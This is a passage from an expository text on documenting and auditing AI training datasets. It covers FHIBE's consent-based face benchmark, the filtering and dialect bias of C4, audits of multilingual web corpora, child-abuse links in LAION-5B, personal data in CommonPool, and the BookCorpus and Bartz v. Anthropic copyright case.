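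*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that sites that host datasets could attach the withdrawal report and the original description to the dataset's permanent identifier, so that an old citation would still lead readers to the warning. This would have helped with MS-Celeb-1M only if the dataset had been given an identifier. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had one, and six of the 60 papers they checked linked to the data. Some datasets have no active creators left to withdraw them. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes letting government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish their own lists of withdrawn benchmarks, with reasons.

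A notice on the original dataset's page would have had a limited effect on its own. Only 12 of the 127 uses in the table involved an original dataset, so most of these researchers had no need to visit its page. The check by journals and conferences is therefore the most promising part of the framework, provided that it covers derivatives and trained models. Authors would also have to say exactly what they used. Peng and colleagues tried to work this out for 446 papers and failed for 42, often because the authors had confused a dataset with one of its derivatives.

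Models trained on MS-Celeb-1M were still common enough in 2025 that researchers included two of them in a test of bias in face recognition. The same researchers had built a dataset designed to avoid MS-Celeb-1M's problems.

### A dataset built with consent

The datasets available for testing face recognition systems for bias consisted mostly of people who had not agreed to be in them. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared 27 datasets used in fairness tests. Only four mentioned consent, and creators had withdrawn seven. The team, at Sony AI, built an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

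Sony hired companies to recruit adults to submit photographs of themselves. Each person signed a form that explained the purpose, the public release of the pictures and the risks, including that strangers might use the pictures to make deepfakes. The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times that. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas in *Gender Shades* other people had assigned these labels from the portraits. Sony used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates, and staff checked the results by eye.

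Consent and pay did not guarantee honest submissions. Sony received 28,703 images for FHIBE and rejected 5,855 for problems with their consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the submitter might not have been the person shown. Staff then searched the web for photographs of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online, or 3.5%. At that rate, searching for the other 1,617 would have found about 57 more. A picture that also appears online may still be genuine, but some people in FHIBE may never have agreed to be there. Xiang and colleagues suspect that their own fairness policies encouraged fraud, because older people and residents of richer countries could earn more.

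The dataset is also uneven, though in an unusual direction. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, while older people and those with lighter skin are underrepresented. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) admit this in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, in answer to the question about subpopulations that Gebru and colleagues proposed. They also disclose that the project excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, so users can see who is missing from a dataset described as "global".

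### What FHIBE revealed

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on FHIBE. Across several tasks, the models most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry. They most often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry. This pattern did not hold for every model. RetinaFace, which finds faces in pictures, was most accurate for one group of women with Asian ancestry and least accurate for a group of men with African ancestry. MTCNN, a model for the same task, did best on a group of women with African ancestry and worst on a group of European men.

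The detailed labels also helped the team look for causes. Three models that judge whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use the pronoun "she". The team traced this gap to hairstyles, which varied more from picture to picture in that group. Models that detect people in a scene were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET, an earlier dataset. For one of these models, the difference on FHIBE disappeared when the team looked only at images in which most of the body was visible, which a simple table of results by skin tone would not have shown.

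The team asked BLIP-2, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures, what the people in the photographs did for a living. Some answers were innocuous, such as "teacher", but others, including "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", followed stereotypes about gender and ancestry. BLIP-2 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about the newest models, but anyone with access to FHIBE can ask them the same questions.

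FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images in each, which is too few to measure a small group's error rate very precisely. Models scored higher on FHIBE than on web photographs for many tasks, probably because the people in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame. A model that does well on FHIBE may therefore do worse on footage from a street camera.

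### The price of consent

The images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 for each one that Sony received. Sony released only 10,318 of them, so each published image cost about $30. Adding $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and the website raises the cost per published image to $74, excluding the wages of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project.

At $30 per image, a dataset as large as MS-Celeb-1M would cost $300 million. A larger project could probably find savings, but the estimate shows why developers still take training images from the web, where the personal data of people who never agreed is free to copy. FHIBE lets developers test for bias without using such images, but it can't replace them for training, because its terms forbid training models on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. Alice Xiang, who led the project, acknowledges in Biometric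 Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing* that it does not solve the problem of training data.

### Withdrawing consent

People in FHIBE can withdraw their consent at any time and keep their payment. According to Hutiri and Hoag, a person sends Sony a request, and staff confirm the person's identity and remove the photographs within 30 days. If possible, staff replace the photographs with pictures of someone of similar age, pronouns and ancestry. Sony then publishes a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it.

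FHIBE's users must register and accept terms that oblige them to delete old versions. In October 2026, when Sony moved FHIBE to a new host, Mozilla Data Collective, it ended all earlier licences and ordered users to delete their copies of the whole dataset, according to Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026). MS-Celeb-1M's creators could not have done the same, because they had no list of who held copies.

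Sony cannot inspect users' computers, so it relies on them to comply. Sony also warns participants in the consent form that withdrawal cannot affect publications or software that others have already derived from their data. Peng and colleagues found the same gap with trained models. FHIBE narrows this gap by banning most training, which is easier for a test set than for a dataset intended for training.

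### Would better data mean better surveillance?

Some critics object that filling the gaps in face datasets could harm the people it is meant to help. If a face recognition system often fails on darker-skinned women, fixing it makes those women easier to track. Companies tied to surveillance were among the users of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which strengthens this objection.

Defenders of better testing can reply that errors also hurt people. A system that confuses two women may lead the police to the wrong one, so poor recognition does not keep a group safe. Xiang and colleagues add that fixing a bias need not involve photographing more people from the affected group. They traced the gap in face matching to hairstyles, so a developer could try to make the model less sensitive to hair. This answers the concern about collecting more pictures of groups who already face a lot of scrutiny, but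 the concern about surveillance remains, because the improved model would also recognise the affected women more reliably on a police camera.

FHIBE's terms prohibit using it to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or certain decisions about immigration. These terms may deter a careful company, but the history of the MS-Celeb-1M licence suggests that they will not stop everyone. They also do not apply to developers who use other data.

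Whether to use a system at all is a separate question from how accurate it is. Collings (2026) reports in *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation* that in June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and more than 60 other organisations urged the British government not to use software that estimates the ages of asylum-seeking children from their faces. A fairness test could show which children the software misjudges most often, but a better score should not settle whether to subject children to it, which is for ministers, courts and legislators to decide.

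### Does measuring bias endanger privacy?

Researchers need to know people's ancestry and age to compare error rates across those groups, but recording these details beside a photograph creates a risk. Gebru and colleagues give privacy as one reason demographic labels are missing. Hutiri and Hoag warn that in some places recording someone's pronouns could expose them to discrimination. Removing names from a face dataset offers limited protection because people can still be identified by their faces.

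Leaving labels such as race out of a dataset does not necessarily protect the people in it, because others can add them. Three of the derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined labelled people by race or ethnicity, and the people pictured had no chance to refuse or correct those labels. Self-reporting gives people that chance. FHIBE's participants knew what Sony would record and could decline to answer some questions, including those on pronouns, disability and pregnancy.

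Sony also withheld participants' most sensitive answers, on disability, pregnancy, height and weight, and published only totals for the whole dataset. This is a sensible compromise, but it means outside researchers can't use FHIBE to find out whether a model fails more often on disabled people.

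## Web scrapes: what filters remove and what they let through

Sony's staff could look at all 10,318 photographs in FHIBE, but the collections that developers use to train language models and image generators are too large for anyone to look through in full. C4, a collection of English web text, has 365 million documents, which would take almost 700 years to read at one a minute without a break. LAION-5B, a collection of links to captioned images, has 5.85 billion entries. The makers of both used software to choose the contents, and other researchers found out what it had kept or removed mostly after release.

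### How C4's makers filtered the web

C4 and LAION-5B both start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and publishes a new archive about once a month. Most of the text in these archives is gibberish or filler, such as menus and error messages, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced C4. Its authors took the archive for April 2019 and cleaned it with a set of simple rules. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, list the main ones:

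- Drop every line that has fewer than three words or does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop.
- Drop every page that has fewer than five sentences or contains "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use.
- Drop every page unless a language detector gives it at least a 99% chance of being English.
- Drop every page that contains any word on a public list of "bad" words.

The English part of the archive contained 1.4 trillion tokens (here, words and punctuation marks). C4 kept 156 billion of them, or 11%. Developers used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their time.

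C4's makers published their rules and code, which is more than many developers did. But running the code cost thousands of dollars, so few people could see the resulting dataset. Dodge and colleagues posted a copy for anyone to download and wrote some of the first documentation of its contents.

### Where the text came from

Google's patent search site supplied more of C4's text than any other website. Google uses software to translate foreign patents into English, and more than 10% of the patents in C4 came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English. The machine-translated share may be lower, because some applicants supply their own translations. Older patents also contain errors from the software that converted scanned pages to text. Models trained on C4 therefore learn partly from text with translation and scanning errors.

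Of 175,000 sampled pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is only a rough guide to the writer's, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent space in an American data centre. But this would have to be extremely common to explain a ratio of more than 3,000 to one.

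C4 also contained answers to published tests. For example, 15% of the reference summaries in XSum, a test of summarising news articles, appeared in C4 word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation. A model trained on C4 could score well by recalling these summaries.

### What the list of bad words removed

C4's makers filtered web pages with a list of bad words originally used to keep embarrassing suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list contains slurs, but also words such as "sex". A search engine loses little by not suggesting a word, but the filter removed a whole page if a listed word appeared once.

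Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this rule. The list removed 30 million pages (7.6% of the total) and 42 billion tokens (21% of the text). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. A longer page has more chances to include a listed word.

The team then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

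Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. In a small sample of removed pages that they read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the removals in that sample therefore matched the list's purpose, but the list also removed many harmless pages from C4, including some about same-sex marriage.

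The removal rate also depended on dialect. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity.

| Dialect that the page most resembles | Share of pages that the list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
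| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate for White-aligned English. One reason is that a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it, which a list cannot take into account. Some Black speakers, for example, use a reclaimed slur among themselves without offence. Human annotators can also misjudge the dialect, though for other reasons.

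However, the list explains only part of the dialect's tiny share of C4. The list left 58% of these pages, and they make up 0.07% of C4's 365 million. Without the list, C4 would have had 395 million pages, and the dialect's share would have been

0.07% × 365 ÷ 0.58 ÷ 395 = 0.11%.

That is still only about one page in 900. Most of the shortage must come from the web itself, from C4's other filters, or from the dialect program, which may miss the dialect on pages that do not read like tweets. The language detector is a plausible cause, since a similar filter discarded the Nigerian posts in Bender and Friedman's hypothetical hospital case, but nobody measured its effect here.

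Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about the affected groups, but they did not test this. They found that a model descended from T5 associated "Jewish" with good qualities more often than it did "Arab", and that positive words were also more common near "Jewish" in C4. They say this does not prove that C4 caused the model's bias.

C4's makers had disclosed the list, so anyone could have guessed that it would remove some medical pages, but finding the 42% figure required comparing the removed pages with the rest. Dodge and colleagues therefore want documentation of web text to describe the excluded text as well as the included text and its sources. Dataset makers could do this with little effort by keeping a random sample of whatever each filter removes. C4's makers would have seen the problem before release if they had made this comparison, though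 they might still have preferred a crude filter to none.

### Corpora with no usable text

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked five large web datasets by hand, including mC4, the multilingual version of C4, which covers 101 languages. They recruited 51 volunteers who together knew roughly 70 languages. For each of 205 corpora (each one language's portion of one dataset), a volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, not language or, where the dataset paired sentences with translations, wrongly translated.

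Fifteen corpora had no usable lines, and 87 had fewer than 50%. A sample of 100 is enough for such a conclusion. If 3% of a corpus were usable, the chance of drawing 100 bad lines in a row would be

0.97<sup>100</sup> = 4.8%,

so a corpus with no good lines in 100 is very probably less than 3% usable, whether it has ten thousand lines or ten billion.

Some of the language labels were wrong. In mC4, much of the text labelled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, which people speak mostly in Rwanda and Uganda. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, JW300, 48 corpora had sign-language codes but contained text in other languages, mostly English or Spanish, probably because the source web pages had videos with sign-language interpreters.

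Developers had missed these problems because they judged the datasets mainly by results in large languages. In mC4, an average of 72% of lines were usable when every language counted equally, but 93% were usable when each language counted in proportion to its size. Eight languages, all of them nearly clean, make up 63% of mC4's lines. As with the hospital's 92% score in the worked example at the start, the overall figure did not show for which people the data was worst.

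The harm falls on speakers of small languages. Kreutzer and colleagues compared their quality ratings with the performance of a translation model trained on two of the datasets and similar material. Across 21 languages, the model translated better where the data was cleaner, with a rank correlation of 0.44 (1 would mean identical rankings). Performance correlated more strongly with the amount of data, at 0.66, and most strongly with the estimated amount of good data, at 0.73. With so few languages, these results are suggestive but not conclusive.

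Mismatched sentence pairs may also teach a model to invent facts, and a reader who relies on the translation cannot see the error. In one pair, the English sentence was about a highway extended towards Los Angeles in 1932, and its Bavarian "translation" was about a German motorway completed in 1938.

Another harm is what Kreutzer and colleagues call "representation washing". A dataset advertised as covering 100 languages gives an impression of progress, and researchers may move on from a language whose corpus contains little usable text. If models trained on the bad data then perform poorly, others may conclude that the language is too hard.

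A better language detector raised the median share of correct material in the worst translation corpora from 14% to 44%, but it also discarded 77.5% of the good sentences. For a language with only a few thousand good sentences, that may leave too little to build anything.

Documentation would have directly helped here. The team recommends publishing a quality score and known problems for each language, and not releasing corpora that contain almost none of the language on their label. Checking 100 lines took between two minutes and two hours, and people who did not speak the language could often do it. On one of the worst datasets, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was usable.

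### Checking newer collections

Web datasets have since grown and their filters have improved, but the filters still fail in language-specific ways. FineWeb2 covers more than a thousand languages, and its makers could not test each one, so they ask users to review the filtering for languages they care about. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) reviews it for Slovak, which has five million speakers and 26.5 million documents in FineWeb2.

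An AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, searched the corpus for systematic defects without being told what to look for. It could search and count freely but open at most 300 documents. For each defect, it wrote a short rule to pick out the affected documents. A native speaker then labelled a sample of the documents each rule picked out, mixed with ordinary documents, without knowing which were which.

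Three runs, each costing less than $3, produced seven rules. The largest problem was a content farm, a network of sites full of machine-generated text. It accounted for 1.4 million documents (5.3% of the corpus) and 12% of the words. In one 2023 crawl, it made up 39% of the Slovak documents. The native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled pages from the farm to be defective, compared with 2 of 25 ordinary documents.

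The native speaker was essential. One rule flagged what seemed to be a farm of machine-translated pages, but the speaker labelled 14 of them and found only one defective. The speaker's work covered 255 documents and is not included in the price of the runs.

Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents that FineWeb2's language detector had scored low. This produced more confirmed rules than any single run of the agent, for less than half the cost. But only the agent measured how common each problem was and explained why the filters had missed it. All seven rules run over the whole corpus in under a second, so anyone can apply them to the next crawl.

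Other recent audits look for patterns across collections. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) samples the word fragments in several Chinese collections, including one with 233 million web pages. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) found that more than 40% of the tokens in major Arabic web collections were duplicated between sources. They treat this overlap as a sign of quality because several independent filtering systems kept the same page. The collections they built this way matched or beat the best single sources. The reasoning is weaker where the systems have similar filters, because they will miss the same problems. Nearly 87% of the Slovak content farm would have passed stricter thresholds than FineWeb2's.

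### LAION-5B and its datasheet

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released LAION-5B in 2022 so that people outside a few large companies could study models that connect images with text. Each entry in the dataset has the web address of an image, a caption and some measurements, and users download the images themselves. The captions are alt text, which website owners write for blind visitors and for when an image fails to load.

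The main filter in *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matched its image. It kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26, which reduced about 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. The score measures only whether the caption fits, so an accurately captioned image of something terrible passes. The team used separate filters for illegal content but kept legal pornography and other offensive images, with scores that let users remove them.

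Unlike C4, LAION-5B came with a full datasheet, *Appendix (LAION-5B)*, which answers the questions that Gebru and colleagues proposed. It warns of sexually explicit, racist and abusive content and of sensitive personal data, and states that nobody notified the people in the images. It also says that models trained on the uncurated data should "under no circumstance" be put into production.

Companies trained the image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of LAION's data despite the warning in its datasheet. The datasheet lists Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, as a sponsor of the dataset, so it probably knew about the warning. The dataset's licence allowed commercial use, so the warning was only advice.

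### Links to images of child abuse

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) (Thiel, 2023). He had started looking that September after another researcher saw worrying keywords in the captions, according to Fortune (2023).

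The team compared the images' digital fingerprints, known as hashes, with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images, without viewing the images themselves. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported the links to such organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian one confirmed matches where possible. There were 1,008 confirmed live links.

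Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April. 404 Media also found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed the possibility that their datasets contained such material.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December and asked users to delete it or remove the links. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because an earlier private warning would have let LAION remove the links before the press revealed that they existed.

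The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and child-protection groups in Canada and Britain. It could do this without opening any links because it had recorded a hash for every image in early 2023 to detect tampering. Anyone who still has the old dataset can compare it with the new one and delete the entries LAION removed. Since LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries, the comparison does not show offenders which links are illegal.

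The true number could be higher than 2,236, which LAION calls an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. The figure covers only images already on the hash lists, which leave out abuse that nobody has reported. LAION also used a type of hash that matches exact copies of a file, so it can miss an image that somebody has resized.

The harm is severe even though the links were a tiny fraction of the dataset. Every download of such an image repeats the violation of a real child, and Stanford warned that the images probably also help models produce new abusive material. Removing a link does not change a model that has already trained on the image. Stanford recommended that distributors withdraw models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After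 Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

Checking the images against hash lists before release would have caught the known abusive ones, and the tools for that already existed. A more candid datasheet would not have prevented the problem, since the existing one already warned of abusive content.

### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool contains 12.8 billion pairs of links and captions. It was released in April 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B, with which it overlaps heavily. Its datasheet says that sensitive data is "highly likely" to be present. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines what kinds of sensitive data the dataset contains and how much.

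Researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to extract the text from the images and flag possible personal details. The software raised many false alarms, for example by treating random digits as account numbers, so they checked the flagged images by eye. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences and social security numbers. They also found a photograph of an unconscious child in hospital, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

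To estimate a total for the whole dataset, the team counted résumés and job application letters. A keyword search flagged 3,770 images, of which 3,634 were still online. After removing illegible and fictitious ones, the team had 805. They kept the 168 for which they could find a real person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three matching details such as a job title or graduation year.

Since the sample was a thousandth of the dataset, the best estimate for the whole is 168,000. The count in another random sample would differ somewhat, typically by about the square root of the count, which is 13. The team used a margin of roughly two and a half times that, partly because it was making several estimates at once:

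168 ± 32 = 136 to 200, or 136,000 to 200,000 in the whole dataset.

The published claim of "at least 136,000" is conservative, both because it is the bottom of this range and because the search missed résumés without the keywords and those of people with no public profile.

The same method exposed a failure in CommonPool's main privacy protection. By default, the download program blurs every face that a detector found. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 random images and examined the 1,445 in which only the second detector found a face. Of these, 854 contained real human faces. Scaled to the full dataset, that is about 109 million images with missed faces, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the faces were very small, so many would be hard to identify, but some were clear and appeared beside a full name.

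The personal data in CommonPool was already on the public web, but people post résumés to find work, and most of the résumés with a known date went online before 2022, when few people could have expected them to be collected for training models. CommonPool may also link to a copy that the person didn't post. The researchers traced one document with a social security number to a social media account in the owner's name, but the dataset linked to a copy on another site, which would remain online if the owner deleted the original. European data protection law covers personal data even when it is public, while California's law exempts some public personal data.

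### What a sample can and cannot find

Documenting every page of a web crawl would take impossible resources, as Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Repair*, point out. This is true, but documentation describes a dataset as a whole, and a description can rest on a sample. A random sample's precision depends almost entirely on its own size, so a bigger dataset does not need a bigger sample. It does depend on how rare the problem is. The table shows how many cases a random sample of each size would contain on average:

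| Problem | Share of the dataset | In 100 items | In 100,000 items | In 12.8 million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-farm pages in Slovak FineWeb2 | 5.3% | 5 | 5,300 | 680,000 |
| Images with unblurred faces in CommonPool | 0.85% | 1 | 850 | 110,000 |
| Verified résumés in CommonPool | 0.0013% | 0 | 1 | 168 |
| Confirmed abuse links in LAION-5B | 0.00002% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One person can find the content farm in an afternoon. Finding the résumés takes a research team with software to narrow the search. Sampling is impractical for the abuse links, because a sample would need about 17 million entries to have a 95% chance of including even one, and somebody would still have to recognise it. The only way to find them is to check the whole dataset against a list, which a computer can do at any scale.

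A web dataset's size is a poor excuse for not reporting its main sources, its quality in each language, the effect of each filter and the rough amount of personal data it contains. Size does make some of the datasheet's questions impossible to answer. Nobody can find out the age or dialect of a billion anonymous writers or ask them for consent, and settling copyright page by page is just as hard. On these questions, the dataset's makers can honestly say only that they do not know, which is a reason for caution about using the data.

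An audit of links also goes out of date. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, about a fifth of them because the website refused access. Two people who download CommonPool a year apart therefore get different datasets under the same name.

### Open data and closed data

Researchers found all these problems in datasets that anyone could download. Schuhmann and colleagues had said that releasing LAION-5B gave the community its first chance to audit a dataset of that size. Their paper compares it with closed datasets, including the 400 million image-text pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP and the 6.6 billion used for Google's BASIC. If the companies built these datasets from the web with similar filters, the data may well contain similar material. The Stanford team scanned only LAION's data, so its findings do not show that open datasets are worse.

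Thiel drew a different lesson, telling reporters that a scrape of the whole web, if made at all, should have stayed within a research operation and not been released without much more rigorous checking. Releasing the dataset openly spread the harm, because LAION could not recall the copies. It also exposed the problem slowly, since Thiel's report came more than a year and a half after the release.

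Thiel and LAION can both be right, because Thiel's argument is about checks before release and LAION's is about who can check afterwards. Re-LAION-5B goes some way towards satisfying both, since users must now give their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading it. Outsiders can still audit the dataset, and LAION has a record of who holds a copy.

Companies that keep their training data closed have little reason to document it openly. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit might encourage companies to disclose less, for fear of legal trouble. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes existing disclosures as vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed data and synthetic data. Companies could keep the data private and still publish details such as the number of hash matches, the main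 websites and the share of text that each filter removed. But readers would have to take those figures on trust unless an independent auditor had access to the data.

Orr adds that even a full list of contents would not explain why developers included or excluded something. C4 supports this, because the finished dataset contains few pages in African American English, but nothing in it shows that a word list removed many more such pages.

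## Books and licences: when nobody records who owns the data

Nobody can trace the owner of every page in a web scrape. Books should be easier to document, because most name their author and say who may copy them. But developers trained well-known language models on collections of books without recording who owned each book. When authors sued one developer, the result depended largely on how the company had obtained each copy.

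### BookCorpus

Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT introduced BookCorpus in 2015 to match film dialogue with passages in the books the films were based on. OpenAI soon used the dataset to train early GPT models, and Google used it to train BERT, an influential language model.

The creators of BookCorpus documented it with one paragraph and six statistics. The paragraph describes 11,038 free books from the web by "yet unpublished authors" but does not name the source, Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, report that the creators had by then stopped distributing the dataset and told visitors to collect their own. Bandy and Vincent obtained the original files through a security flaw in the creators' website and used them to answer the datasheet questions that Gebru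 and colleagues had proposed.

Many of the free books in BookCorpus came with limits on copying. A sentence asking readers who had not bought the book to buy it from Smashwords appeared 788 times. Another, stating that the book was free but that nobody could reproduce or distribute it, appeared 109 times. Bandy and Vincent conclude that distributing BookCorpus broke the terms of many books, though they leave the exact nature of the violations to copyright experts. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 now cost money, though their authors could not recall the free copies.

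The dataset also contained only 7,185 different books, not the 11,038 its creators reported. The other 3,853 files were extra copies, and six books appeared five times each. This probably happened because Smashwords lists a book under several genres and BookCorpus had a folder for each genre. Bandy and Vincent did not test how the duplicates affected BERT or GPT. However, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), the AI company Anthropic found that training on several copies of a text made a model memorise it and perform less well.

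Romance made up 26% of the files, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. The duplicates make this skew look smaller than it was. A folder can hold a file only once, so the 2,880 files in the romance folder were all different books:

2,880 ÷ 7,185 = 40%.

Four in ten of the books were romances, some with explicit sex. Bandy and Vincent worry that a model could repeat these books' gender stereotypes in settings where nobody expects them.

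A list of the books, with each one's web address, genres and licence terms, would have exposed all of these problems. Repeated addresses would have revealed the duplicates, and whoever filled in the terms would have had to look at the copyright notices. The creators almost certainly had the addresses, because their software needed them to download the books. It is less certain that they would have acted on the notices, but the developers of later models would have had the chance to do so.

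### Books3 and the Pile

In December 2020, the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets for training language models. One was a newer version of BookCorpus. Another was Books3, a set of 196,640 books from the pirate site Bibliotik.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, knew that Books3 was pirated when he downloaded it in early 2021, according to the same court's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The company then took at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen) and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, two larger pirate collections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. Anthropic took the books despite knowing their source, just as dozens of research teams used the autism photographs despite their frank description.

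In 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance had Books3 taken offline, but copies continued to circulate. By then Anthropic had become uneasy about training on pirated books, and in 2024 it began buying millions of printed ones, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

### What Bartz v. Anthropic separated

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company defended itself by claiming fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. To apply it, a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the work's market.

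Anthropic argued that it had copied the books for a single purpose, to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup instead considered each kind of copying separately:

| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train its models | Yes | The purpose was very different from that of the books, and the authors did not claim that the chatbot Claude gave users copies of their work |
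| Scanned printed books it had bought | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared the scans |
| Downloaded pirated books and kept them in a permanent library | No | Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept them even after deciding not to train on them |

The first ruling is the most disputed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, Alsup declined to count two kinds of harm to authors: competition from large numbers of new works written with AI, and lost fees for licensing books as training data. Another judge would not be bound by this decision and could count either. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling.

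The decision makes provenance legally important. Anthropic held both pirated and scanned copies of some of the same books, and it was entitled to keep the scanned copies but not the pirated ones, even if the text was identical. Only a record of where each file came from can tell them apart. A datasheet that lists "books" as a source, or even gives every title, would not be enough.

### The catalogues that identified the owners

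The authors had asked to represent everyone whose books Anthropic had pirated. Anthropic objected that working out which books it had downloaded, and who owned them, would be a nightmare. In July 2025 Alsup disagreed, largely because the company had already done much of the work of identifying the books.

Along with the books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, Anthropic had downloaded catalogues of titles, authors, ISBNs (the standard numbers that identify published books) and hashes. According to the class certification order, its staff used such information to find duplicates, study which kinds of book improved a model, and stop Claude from reciting protected text. The lawyers could also use it to find the books' owners.

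Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3 because its files "came with fewer fields of metadata" and were less complete, which made titles and authors too hard to identify, according to MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025). An author whose book was only in Books3 was therefore left out of the class, although Anthropic had pirated that book too. Many popular authors could still qualify because the collections overlapped. Of 82 popular titles an expert looked for, at least 65 appeared in each of the three collections.

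Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin approved it on 20 July 2026. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the number of works as 482,460, so each is worth

$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 = $3,109

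before legal fees and costs. This is about four times $750, the usual minimum that a court awards for infringing a work.

Anthropic downloaded seven million files, but the list of works in the settlement is only about 7% as long. This is partly because some files were duplicates. The settlement also covers only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and were registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. An author whose book was never registered received nothing, however clear the copying was. Owners of the listed works were easy to reach, and by April 2026 they had claimed 91.3% of the works.

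The payment does not give Anthropic a licence for the future. Owners gave up their claims over past copying of the listed books, but can still sue over Claude's outputs or over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

### The ROSS ruling

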